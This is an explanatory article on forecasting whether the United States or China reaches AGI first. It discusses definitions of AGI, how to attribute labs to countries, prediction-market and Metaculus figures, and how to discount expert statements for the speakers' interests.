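# Forecasts of whether the United States or China reaches AGI first

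## What it means for a country to reach AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of whether the United States or China reaches AGI first give a probability for each country, and the better ones also estimate how many months will separate them. People debating AI policy rely on these estimates. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

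Participants in panel discussions at the University of Pennsylvania criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, with unclear timelines, metrics and theories of victory, according to Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025). The United States and China may also not be pursuing the same goal. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

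### The laboratories and their materials

Countries seldom build AI systems themselves. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a platform that pools volunteers' predictions, gave an 87 percent chance that the group that builds the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation, and an 11 percent chance that it will be part of a government project. So "the United States reaches AGI" will most likely mean that an American company builds it.

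The main American laboratories are OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Among Chinese companies, the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) highlights Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). ByteDance, which created TikTok, also trains large models.

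These companies compete to build frontier models, which are at or near the best capability available at a given date. A large part of the cost is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute comes from AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series, which need stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough. Export controls are the American and allied rules that limit sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them. The American restrictions on advanced chips date from 2022 and apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains.

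Capability can also move between countries without any chips crossing a border. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US government accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, and China denies it.

### Definitions of AGI and their effect on the answer

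*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey of the field, lists eight definitions of AGI in use. Language models drafted most of the survey, and researchers checked it. One of the less demanding definitions requires a system that does most jobs as well as a typical person. Others require a system that beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, or one that automates nearly all of AI research. The choice of definition can shift forecasts by decades. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

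Two Metaculus questions show the same effect on a shorter scale. The platform opened the first in January 2020, and an early copy has the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In that wording, a single system had to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, at the level of a now-dated competition prize;
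- score 90 percent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus's question was about AGI in 2020, but it has since been retitled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which describes something less than AGI.

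The harder question concerns a "general" system. Its criteria include passing a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, scoring highly on exam questions and programming problems, and robotically assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces these criteria on a play-money prediction market. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. About 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered the two questions, respectively.

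A three-year difference in when AGI arrives can change which country reaches it first. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put American models around six months ahead. A lead of that size strongly favours the United States if AGI is one year away, but much less so if it is four years away, because China would have more time to obtain chips or find a better method.

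The model car requirement also matters because it adds physical work to the definition, which brings in an industry where China is strong. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, according to the Stanford AI Index figures in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. However, factory robots are weak evidence about whether a country can build a machine that follows any instruction sheet.

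Laboratories' own definitions vary just as widely. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which "Level 2 AGI" only has to equal or slightly beat an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also notes definitions based on economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits. A Chinese laboratory that gave its model away could fail to meet that test even if the model were as capable as an American rival's. On a loose enough definition, the race is already over. Third Way's *What is the artificial intelligence singularity* recounts the economist Tyler Cowen's view that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 already qualifies as AGI.

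### Four events that "first" can mean

A laboratory may build a working system in house, then announce it, put it into wide use, and finally use it to change its country's economy or military position. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between existence, deployment and the onset of social transformation. Announcement matters separately because forecasting platforms usually settle their questions on it. Both Metaculus questions use the date when someone publicly describes the system.

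Governments can also announce that their country has AGI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) asked whether a government would officially claim by the end of July 2026 that its own country had AGI, whether or not experts agreed. It told forecasters to weigh the political incentives for such a claim.

Which country reaches AGI first can depend on which milestone counts. Perry World House says the United States leads in frontier models, computing infrastructure and investment but trails in diffusion, adoption and public trust. An American company could therefore build AGI first while Chinese firms put it to work sooner. The economic effects may also take a long time to appear. Productivity gains from electrification in American factories came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software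 spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But CNAS argues that a state with AGI gains power only if the system does valuable tasks at a competitive cost.

The existence of AGI is the hardest of the four events to observe. A developer may hold a system back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Outsiders with access might still disagree about whether it is AGI, since benchmarks test narrow tasks better than broad ability. CNAS acknowledges that AGI may not emerge in a single, observable step.

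An American laboratory could build AGI in January and announce it in September, while a Chinese laboratory builds it in June and announces it in July. China would then be first to announce by two months, even though the United States built AGI five months earlier. When the real lead is about six months, one long period of internal testing is enough to reverse the order in this way. Forecasts judged by announcements are therefore partly forecasts of how secretive each laboratory will be.

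### Assigning a system to a country

One way to decide which country an AI system belongs to is the test in American export law, which is based on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is in California, so its systems would count as American. Under the RAND Forecasting Initiative's looser wording, an organisation "based in or affiliated with" a country, they could count as both British and American. The ambiguity affects a leading candidate. In a 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?*, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet a 34.6 percent chance, ahead of OpenAI at 21.2 percent and Anthropic at 18.2 percent.

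Chinese laboratories raise the opposite problem, because the computers they use may be abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they used remotely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware. A model that ByteDance trained this way in Malaysia would still be Chinese under the parent test.

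The US Commerce Department applied the same logic in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), its new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) interprets the rule more broadly, as also covering companies under Chinese ownership or control. A Chinese-controlled firm whose own headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore would be covered only under the broader reading.

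Open weights also make it harder to decide which country reached AGI first. If a Chinese team downloads an American model and trains it further until it becomes AGI, both countries have contributed. The most workable rule is to credit whoever did the training that made the system AGI. The same rule covers distillation, where the stronger model's owner contributed unwillingly.

The Manifold question *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* credits a joint project to the organisation that leads the research, even if another supplies the money and infrastructure. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers still led the work, Anthropic would be credited. When companies from two countries work together, this rule settles which country was first only if one side clearly leads the research.

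### Lead and lag

A country's lead is how much earlier it reaches a level of capability than the other country does. The same interval is the other country's lag. For AGI, the lead is the period when only one country has the technology. Theft could shorten that period. CNAS advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

Many published gaps are not in months at all. The Stanford AI Index put the lead of Anthropic's best model at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed". That is compatible with a lag of six months. As a rough rule,

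lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points the leader gains per month.

A three-point lead amounts to six months if the leader gains half a point a month, but only one month if it gains three points a month. Rankings are an even worse measure of a lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press, because other companies had released new models.

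A lead in computing power also has to be converted into time. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. At that pace, a tenfold gap equals 17 to 20 months of growth. The lag in capability may be much shorter if the follower uses its chips more efficiently or copies the leader's methods. Other inputs translate into time even less directly. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that this does not relieve its shortage of advanced chips and memory.

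Today's lag between the United States and China is evidence about the lag when one of them reaches AGI, but chip supply, export controls or AI systems that speed up AI research could lengthen or shorten it a lot before then.

### A question that can be settled

Existing platform questions leave many of these points open, and Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* even resolves to "yes" if either country makes an announcement. A better question needs judges, because no public test covers nearly all cognitive work. A bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage offers a useful pattern: its judges decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, so that a system does not fail merely because nobody has tried the task. With that device, the question could read:

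*Will a developer from the United States or from China be the first to have AGI, and how many months later will a developer from the other country have it?*

- A system counts as AGI if a panel of independent experts finds that it can do at least 95 percent of a fixed list of tasks as well as a typical professional. The list covers occupations that people can carry out entirely at a computer. Physical work does not count. An untried task counts as done if the panel judges that the system could do it for at most $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort.
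- The date that matters is the day the system first had this ability inside the developer's organisation. The panel sets it from evidence that emerges within two years of the first public demonstration. If the evidence is too thin, the date of the demonstration stands. Forecasters answer separately for the first announcement.
- A developer belongs to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters on that date. China includes Hong Kong and Macau. A government project belongs to that government, and a joint project to the organisation that led the research. The location of the chips and the origin of any open weights or distilled outputs make no difference, provided the developer itself carried out the training that took the system past the test.
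- The lead runs until a developer from the other country passes the same test with a system that it trained itself. A downloaded or stolen copy does not end the lead; a distilled model does.
- The possible outcomes are the United States, China, other (a third country, a project without a clear leader, or a tie that the panel cannot break) and no AGI by the end of 2040.

The last outcome, no AGI by the deadline, separates doubt about whether AGI will arrive from doubt about who will build it. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might put 60 percent on the United States and 20 percent on no AGI by 2040. The conditional forecast, which is the probability of an American win given that AGI arrives by 2040, is then 60 ÷ 80, or 75 percent.

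## What crowd forecasts say about the United States and China

No major forecasting platform seems to have put a carefully worded question to a large crowd on whether the United States or China will reach AGI first. The AGI questions listed on Metaculus in late October 2026 cover when AGI will arrive, what kind of organisation will build it and what the economy will look like five years later, but not which country will be first. The closest question, on which laboratory will develop AGI first, had 98 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the question on the date of the first general AI system.

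Forecasts on other platforms address the question less directly. The Information reported around the end of 2025 that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI the following year, but those odds cover only one company. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* concerned a puzzle-solving contest. Its 23 forecasters gave 29 percent to OpenAI and 6 percent to DeepSeek, the only Chinese laboratory among the possible answers. They gave 28 percent to "Another organization", which was the correct answer.

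The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers when AGI will arrive, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and government restrictions, but neither focuses on which country will reach AGI first.

One market has a title that looks like the missing question. On Manifold, *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* stood at 60 percent in May 2026, with three traders. The market resolves to "yes" if a government body, major research organisation or established technology company in either country claims to have AGI, even if scientists dispute the claim. It resolves to "no" only if neither country makes such an announcement by the end of 2030. So

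chance that the US is first + chance that China is first = 60 percent.

A split of 58 to 2 in favour of either country fits that equation, so the number doesn't show which one is more likely to be first. It is three people's estimate of the chance that anyone in the two countries will claim AGI this decade. Separate answers for United States first, China first and neither would have fixed the question.

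### From laboratories to countries

The most useful crowd forecast of which country will reach AGI first is a Metaculus question about which laboratory will. In 2025, 61 forecasters gave three companies with American parents a combined 74 percent chance. By June 2026 the number of forecasters had grown to 78, according to the list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*. The combined chance is a lower bound for the United States, because including other American companies or a government project could only raise it.

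| Percent | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| OpenAI | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| Anthropic | 18.2 | 26.4 |
| **Lower bound for the United States** | **74.0** | **81.1** |
| Everyone else, the upper bound for China | 26.0 | 18.9 |
| Lower bound for the United States if DeepMind counts as British | 39.4 | 48.0 |

China would reach its upper bound only if the whole remainder belonged to Chinese developers, with nothing left for Meta, SpaceXAI or a third country. In general,

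chance for the US = lower bound + (remainder × American share of the remainder).

If half of the remainder is American, the United States has an 87 percent chance of reaching AGI first on the 2025 figures and about a 91 percent chance on the June 2026 figures. The forecasters did not estimate that share, so a single number requires outside evidence about how strong the unnamed competitors are.

In the June figures, "Other" has 10.5 percent, which leaves 8.4 percent for two answers that the list does not name. If both are American companies, the lower bound for the United States rises to 89.5 percent and the upper bound for China falls to 10.5 percent. If one is Chinese, China's share could exceed 10.5 percent.

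Alphabet's nationality matters more than the remainder. If the judges counted Google DeepMind as British because of its London headquarters, the June lower bound for the United States would fall to 48 percent, and the lost probability would go to Britain rather than China. Traders have argued about DeepMind's nationality in the comments on Manifold's *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important*. One listed DeepMind as a British asset. Another replied that it belongs to Google and that the United States would stop Britain from nationalising it once it reached AGI.

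A forecaster who is unsure how the judges would rule can weight the two cases by their probabilities. If there is a 90 percent chance that the judges would count DeepMind as American, the June lower bound is 48.0 + 0.9 × 33.1, or about 78 percent.

Anthropic gained eight points between the two dates, but shifts among the three American companies cancel out in the country total. The American lower bound rose only because the remainder shrank. Forecasters may have lowered their estimates for Chinese laboratories, or for Meta and SpaceXAI, but it is not possible to tell which from the published figures. The 17 additional forecasters may also have held different views from the first 61.

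Play-money traders also favoured Google DeepMind. The Information reported that it led two Manifold markets on who will develop AGI first, so the laboratory's nationality matters for interpreting those markets too.

The Metaculus figures are best read as conditional on AGI arriving before the question closes at the end of 2075. Because they cover that whole period, they are little help in judging which country would be first if AGI arrived early. A forecaster who expects America's advantage to fade could give the United States a 90 percent chance if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 60 percent chance if it arrives in the 2040s, and still have an overall forecast close to the crowd's.

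### Growth, computing power and frontier laboratories

Manifold also has a market that names countries, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* In December 2025, its 25 traders gave the United States 39 percent, China 22 percent, Singapore 6 percent, and Britain and India 5 percent each. Counting only the United States and China, the American share is 39 ÷ 61, or 64 percent, well below the lower bound from the laboratory question.

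The market is about a different event, though. The winner is the first country whose real GDP grows at an annualised rate above 30 percent for at least one quarter (about 6.8 percent in three months), provided the market's author judges that the growth is clearly due to AI. An American company could build AGI years before the American economy grew that fast. A small economy could reach that rate sooner than a large one because it would need fewer new data centres and factories, which may be why Singapore ranks above Britain. The 22 percent for China is a forecast about putting AI to use, which depends as much on factories, regulation and public acceptance as on the quality of the best model.

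Other questions use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) asks about the gap in training compute between the largest AI models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. The median of 23 forecasters was 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 6.1×10²⁴ to 1.6×10²⁶. By June 2026, the median had risen to 3.6×10²⁵, with 28 forecasters.

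That median is hard to take literally. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the largest known model in September 2025 was Grok 4, at an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest model from a non-authoritarian country is still that size in 2030, a gap of 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP would require an authoritarian country to train a model with 93 percent as much compute. If the largest model reaches 10²⁸ FLOP, the same gap would require 99.6 percent as much. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, used about 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP.

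It seems more likely that many forecasters answered early and never returned than that they expect near-parity. The question's range also stops at 5×10²⁶, so people who expect a larger gap can only put weight on "above the upper limit", which held 11.3 percent of the distribution. A ratio would have been more informative than a difference, because a gap of 3×10²⁵ is large between small models and trivial between huge ones. The term "authoritarian countries" also covers more than China.

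The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether an American entity, and separately whether a non-American one, will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. In December 2025, its *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 81 percent for an American entity and 55 percent for a non-American one. The two add up to more than 100 percent because both can succeed. These forecasts imply at least a 26 percent chance (81 − 55) that only an American entity succeeds and at most a 19 percent chance (100 − 81) that only a non-American one does.

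Neither figure is specific to China, since a French or Emirati model would also count as non-American. The question also doesn't show who reaches the threshold first. A Chinese model trained in May 2027 would settle the non-American half even if an American model had settled the other half a year earlier.

Among questions with "China" in the title, Metaculus' *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* drew the most forecasters. Its 158 forecasters put the probability at 83 percent, and a copy from December 2024 shows that it had resolved to "yes". In May 2023, Wildeford (2023) posed a broader version, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* Forty-three people put the probability at 85 percent, and it resolved to "yes" that September. A commenter on Manifold noted that, under a related Metaculus question, the United Arab Emirates had produced the first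 frontier model outside the United States.

The crowd was right in both cases, but the threshold was low. Few people would name the United Arab Emirates as a contender to build AGI first. A fixed threshold shows when a country enters the field, but not how far it is behind the leader.

### How soon a Chinese model might match an American one

In April 2026, Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, estimated when there would be an open-source AI with the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasters' average date was 15 December 2026, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. The question does not mention China, and the date is not a forecast of when China will catch up, because an open model from Meta would have counted and a closed Chinese model would not.

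On the later question, Sentinel gave a 73 percent chance, with a range of 65 to 80 percent, that a Chinese model would reach the level of Fable, another Anthropic model, by March 2027. It defined that level as a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145 that November. Chinese developers would therefore need to gain about 15 points in roughly 16 months.

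When a reader asked whether the two estimates conflicted, a Sentinel forecaster replied that they seemed consistent because Mythos and Fable were at a similar level. An average date in December for one event is compatible with a 73 percent chance of the other by March. The forecaster added that Chinese developers would reach that level if current trends continued, but a shortage of chips could stop them.

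Of these forecasts, these estimates come closest to measuring the lag in months. Mythos already existed in April 2026, so the average date for an open-source equivalent implies a lag of at least eight months, and the range of dates implies a lag of anywhere from about one month to about two years. These estimates concern how soon others can match a known model, which is easier than arriving first because the follower knows that the result is possible and can study the leader's product.

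### Bets on leaderboards

Several markets about China depend on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* covered 2025. Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* lists a 2026 contract with $250,000 of trading, and Orrery, under the same title, identifies it as a Polymarket contract. Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* runs to the end of 2026 and had 195 traders and $25,000 of trading by about June.

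A winning contract pays one dollar, so a price of two cents corresponds to a chance of about 2 percent.

| Deadline | What a Chinese model must do | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 (Robinhood) | Rank first alone, or tied only with other Chinese models | 2 cents |
| 30 June 2026 (Accrue) | Have the highest score; a tie is enough | About 2 cents in May 2026 (Orrery) |
| 31 December 2026 (Polymarket) | Have a strictly higher score than every other model at some point | 6 to 8 cents in May and June 2026 |

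The treatment of ties matters when scores are close. The Next Web (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 points in March 2026 and ByteDance's best model at 1,464. On the scale that such ratings normally use, the expected share of votes for the leader is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56 percent.

So users would choose the American model in 56 of 100 comparisons, ignoring ties. Accounts of the ranking's history also differ. The Next Web writes that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* treats a Chinese first place on a major leaderboard as yet to happen. Different leaderboards, or different rules for ties, might explain part of the disagreement.

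Even a perfectly worded contract of this kind would be a poor guide to AGI. Users vote on the answers they like in ordinary conversation, which is a small part of cognitive work. The site ranks only models that a developer has made available for testing, while the first AGI may stay inside a laboratory for months. Readers can also infer almost nothing about the size of the lag from which model ranks first. If a Chinese laboratory matched every American model one month late, it might never top the ranking, and contracts on it would pay nothing, just as they would if it were two years late.

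A question about the top three better measures how close the two countries are, and the crowd did badly on it. In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024) asked whether a Chinese organisation's model would rank among the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year. The final forecast from 88 people was 30 percent. DeepSeek-R1 reached third place in January 2025, less than four months after the question opened. One miss does not prove that the crowd underrates China, since events with a 30 percent chance are not rare.

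The question defines "Chinese organization" well. An organisation qualifies if its headquarters are in mainland China, if most of its language-model work takes place there, or if mainland entities own or control at least half of it. This would include a company that moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its researchers in Beijing, which a rule based only on headquarters would miss.

Questions that rely on an index can also end without a result. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek’s highest scoring* (2025) was to be resolved using DeepSeek's published score on the last day of 2025. An administrator voided the question, so it provided no evidence of how accurately the crowd had forecast DeepSeek's score.

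### Why the crowds may be wrong

In June 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033. By late October it was November 2030, with roughly the same number of forecasters. This shift of more than two years should carry over to the country question, because an earlier date favours the United States. The laboratory forecast may lag behind such changes if forecasters do not return to update it, and they have little reason to hurry because they may not receive final scores until 2076.

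Prediction markets are supposed to solve this problem by paying people to correct mistakes, but the incentive is weak when the correction is small and the wait is long. Someone who bought "no" at 94 cents in Polymarket's December contract in June 2026 could gain at most 6 cents, or 6.4 percent, over about half a year. Traders may therefore leave a "yes" price at 6 cents even when they think the true chance is lower. The wait would be far longer for a contract about AGI in the 2030s.

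Manifold traders mostly bet play money, so they lack even this incentive. Some have reputations to protect, and play-money markets can be accurate when many people take part, but a market with three traders moves whenever one of them changes her mind. Some Metaculus questions have almost as few participants. Only eight people answered *What will be the US : China ratio for the number*, which is about significant machine-learning systems. Their median for one of the years was about 4.2 American systems for each Chinese one. This ratio compares how many significant systems the two countries produce and leaves out how good each country's best one is.

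Near-term markets may benefit from inside knowledge. The Information reports that companies are trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and that bets on a single OpenAI release had reached nearly $10 million. An employee may know next month's release date, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which country will build AGI several years from now.

The forecasters' location may also bias their forecasts. Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi, Polymarket, Good Judgment and the RAND Forecasting Initiative are all American and publish their questions in English. Americans probably make up a large share of the participants, and few participants are likely to follow Chinese laboratories through Chinese-language sources. Participants might favour the American companies whose products they use every day, or overrate China after years of warnings from Washington. The platforms do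 not publish forecasts by nationality for these questions, so the size and direction of any bias are unknown.

A RAND comparison of methods for forecasting China's chipmaking equipment found that a structured expert workshop was slightly more accurate than a crowd, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026).

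## How to weigh expert and think-tank estimates

Most published expert opinion on the race comes from one-off remarks on stage, on social media or in interviews, rather than from structured forecasting workshops. Several Chinese researchers gave their views at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates an abridged transcript. *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports an exchange in June 2026 between Elon Musk and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

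Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) mentions a remark by Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* gives the view of Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI. The oldest estimate is from Julian Hazell's 2023 blog post about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

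| Who and when | Claim | Number | What the speaker stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian Hazell, 2023 | The US is "much more likely" to create transformative AI before China | 70 percent confidence in the sentence | No obvious stake |
| Jensen Huang, November 2025 | China will "win" in AI | None | Looser export controls would let Nvidia sell more chips to China |
| Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), Alibaba, January 2026 | The leading AI company will be Chinese in three to five years | 20 percent | Pessimism supports requests for chips and funding |
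| Yao Shunyu, Tencent, January 2026 | The same | "Quite high" | He had recently joined Tencent to lead its AI work |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu, January 2026 | China's gap with the US "might still be widening" | None | Pessimism supports requests for state help, but could hurt Zhipu's newly listed shares |
| Elon Musk, June 2026 | A Chinese rival to Anthropic's Fable 5 will "probably" arrive in the first quarter of 2027 | About 6½ to 9½ months from the remark | His company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic |
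| Tang Jie, June 2026 | It "won't take that long" | Less than Musk's figure | Zhipu had just released a new model, GLM-5.2 |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI, July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 matches "the best public models from Q1 2026" at agent-based coding | A lag of about 3½ to 6½ months | OpenAI competes with Moonshot |
| David Sacks, undated | The US is "only six to nine months ahead" | 6 to 9 months | He argues against new regulation of AI companies |

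A forecaster can put each statement through five checks:

1. Restate it as a claim that a judge could settle.
2. Note its date and what it takes AGI to be.
3. Discount it for the speaker's interests.
4. Compare the speaker's earlier forecasts with what happened.
5. Find out whether it relies on the same data as other estimates.

### Restating the claim

Hazell's 70 percent is his confidence in a vaguely worded sentence, although it looks like the chance that the United States will be first. A reader pointed this out and asked instead for the probability that the United States creates transformative AI before China, and for the same probability if the technology arrives within 5 to 15 years. Hazell accepted the point. He had written his conclusions first and added the percentages afterwards.

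The chance he would give the United States could well be higher than 70 percent. Suppose he would put it at 90 percent if "much more likely" is right and at 60 percent if it is wrong. Then

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 percent.

Hazell also gave 65 percent to a statement that combined three claims: that China could still matter in second place, that second place might mean being only a year or two behind, and that the gap would probably grow. When the reader asked which claim he meant, he gave them 90, 90 and 80 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 percent. Reading the original figure as the chance of a growing gap would have understated his estimate by 15 points.

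Huang's remark is a slogan that could refer to AGI, sales or the number of users, and it has no deadline. Other statements include a number but don't estimate who will reach AGI first. For example, Chatham House quotes the investor Martin Casado as seeing an "80 per cent chance" that the AI entrepreneurs he meets use a Chinese open-source model, which is an estimate of adoption.

Paraphrases can also turn a warning into a forecast. ANI's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a post by Sacks as a warning that China is winning the AI race. In the post, Sacks wrote that if regulation bogs America down, "we'll watch our lead evaporate", which implies that America is still ahead.

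Musk and Tang did better, because they named a model and a rough date. But they did not say what would count as matching Fable 5. On Arena.ai's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the parts of a program that users see, Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 in July, about a month after the exchange. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 overall. A question that a judge could settle would be: *Will a Chinese developer release a model by the end of 2026 that scores at least as high as Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index?*

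Tang's reply could also be right without China having gained any ground. Fable 5 was already out in June, so a Chinese equivalent in December would mean a lag of at least six months.

### Checking the date and the definition

Lin's estimate is the clearest probability in the table, but news reports changed it. The moderator at AGI-Next asked how likely it was that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin answered 20 percent and called this "already very optimistic". Geopolitechs' translation, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), gives the same number.

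| Source | Number | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Both translations | 20 percent | The leading AI company is Chinese |
| Bloomberg | Less than 20 percent | A Chinese company leapfrogs the likes of OpenAI and Anthropic "with fundamental breakthroughs" |
| South China Morning Post | Less than 20 percent | A Chinese company surpasses the likes of Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| CNN | "Below 20 percent" | A Chinese company overtakes the American frontrunners |

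The last three versions come from Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*, an excerpt in OODA Loop's *China AI has less than 20% chance to exceed US*, and Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. They describe different events, which matters more than the difference between 20 percent and slightly less. A company could take the lead by applying known methods better than its rivals, without a fundamental breakthrough. It could also pass Google DeepMind and OpenAI while still trailing Anthropic.

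None of these events is the arrival of AGI. Lin's estimate covers January 2029 to January 2031, so it probably overstates China's chances if AGI arrives in 2027 and is little help if it arrives in 2040. It also predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Lin had left Alibaba by March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *The Alibaba engineer behind Qwen who walked away* (2026).

Yao's view also depends on the date. He thought a Chinese company had a good chance of leading within three to five years. But when the moderator asked which company would most likely lead a new basic approach to building AI if one emerged by 2027, he named OpenAI. He also said that to lead, China would need progress in chipmaking, business customers who are more willing to pay, and more researchers who take risks.

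Bloomberg grouped Yao with the speakers who doubted that China would overtake the United States soon. Someone who read only that report would miss the panel's main disagreement.

### Discounting for interest

A claim is weaker evidence if the speaker's interests would probably have led them to make it even if it were false, though those interests do not make it false. How much to discount the claim depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

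Suppose a forecaster gives China a 20 percent chance of winning, which is odds of 1 to 4. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Huang would predict a Chinese victory if China were going to win, and a 60 percent chance that he would if it were not. After hearing his prediction, she multiplies her odds by 80/60, which raises them to 1 to 3, or a 25 percent chance.

The same prediction would count for much more if it came from someone with the opposite interest. Suppose that person had a 30 percent chance of making it if China were going to reach AGI first, and a 5 percent chance otherwise. The prediction would then multiply the odds by six, raising China's chance from 20 to 60 percent. All these inputs are invented, but a forecaster who writes them down has to state how much she trusts the speaker.

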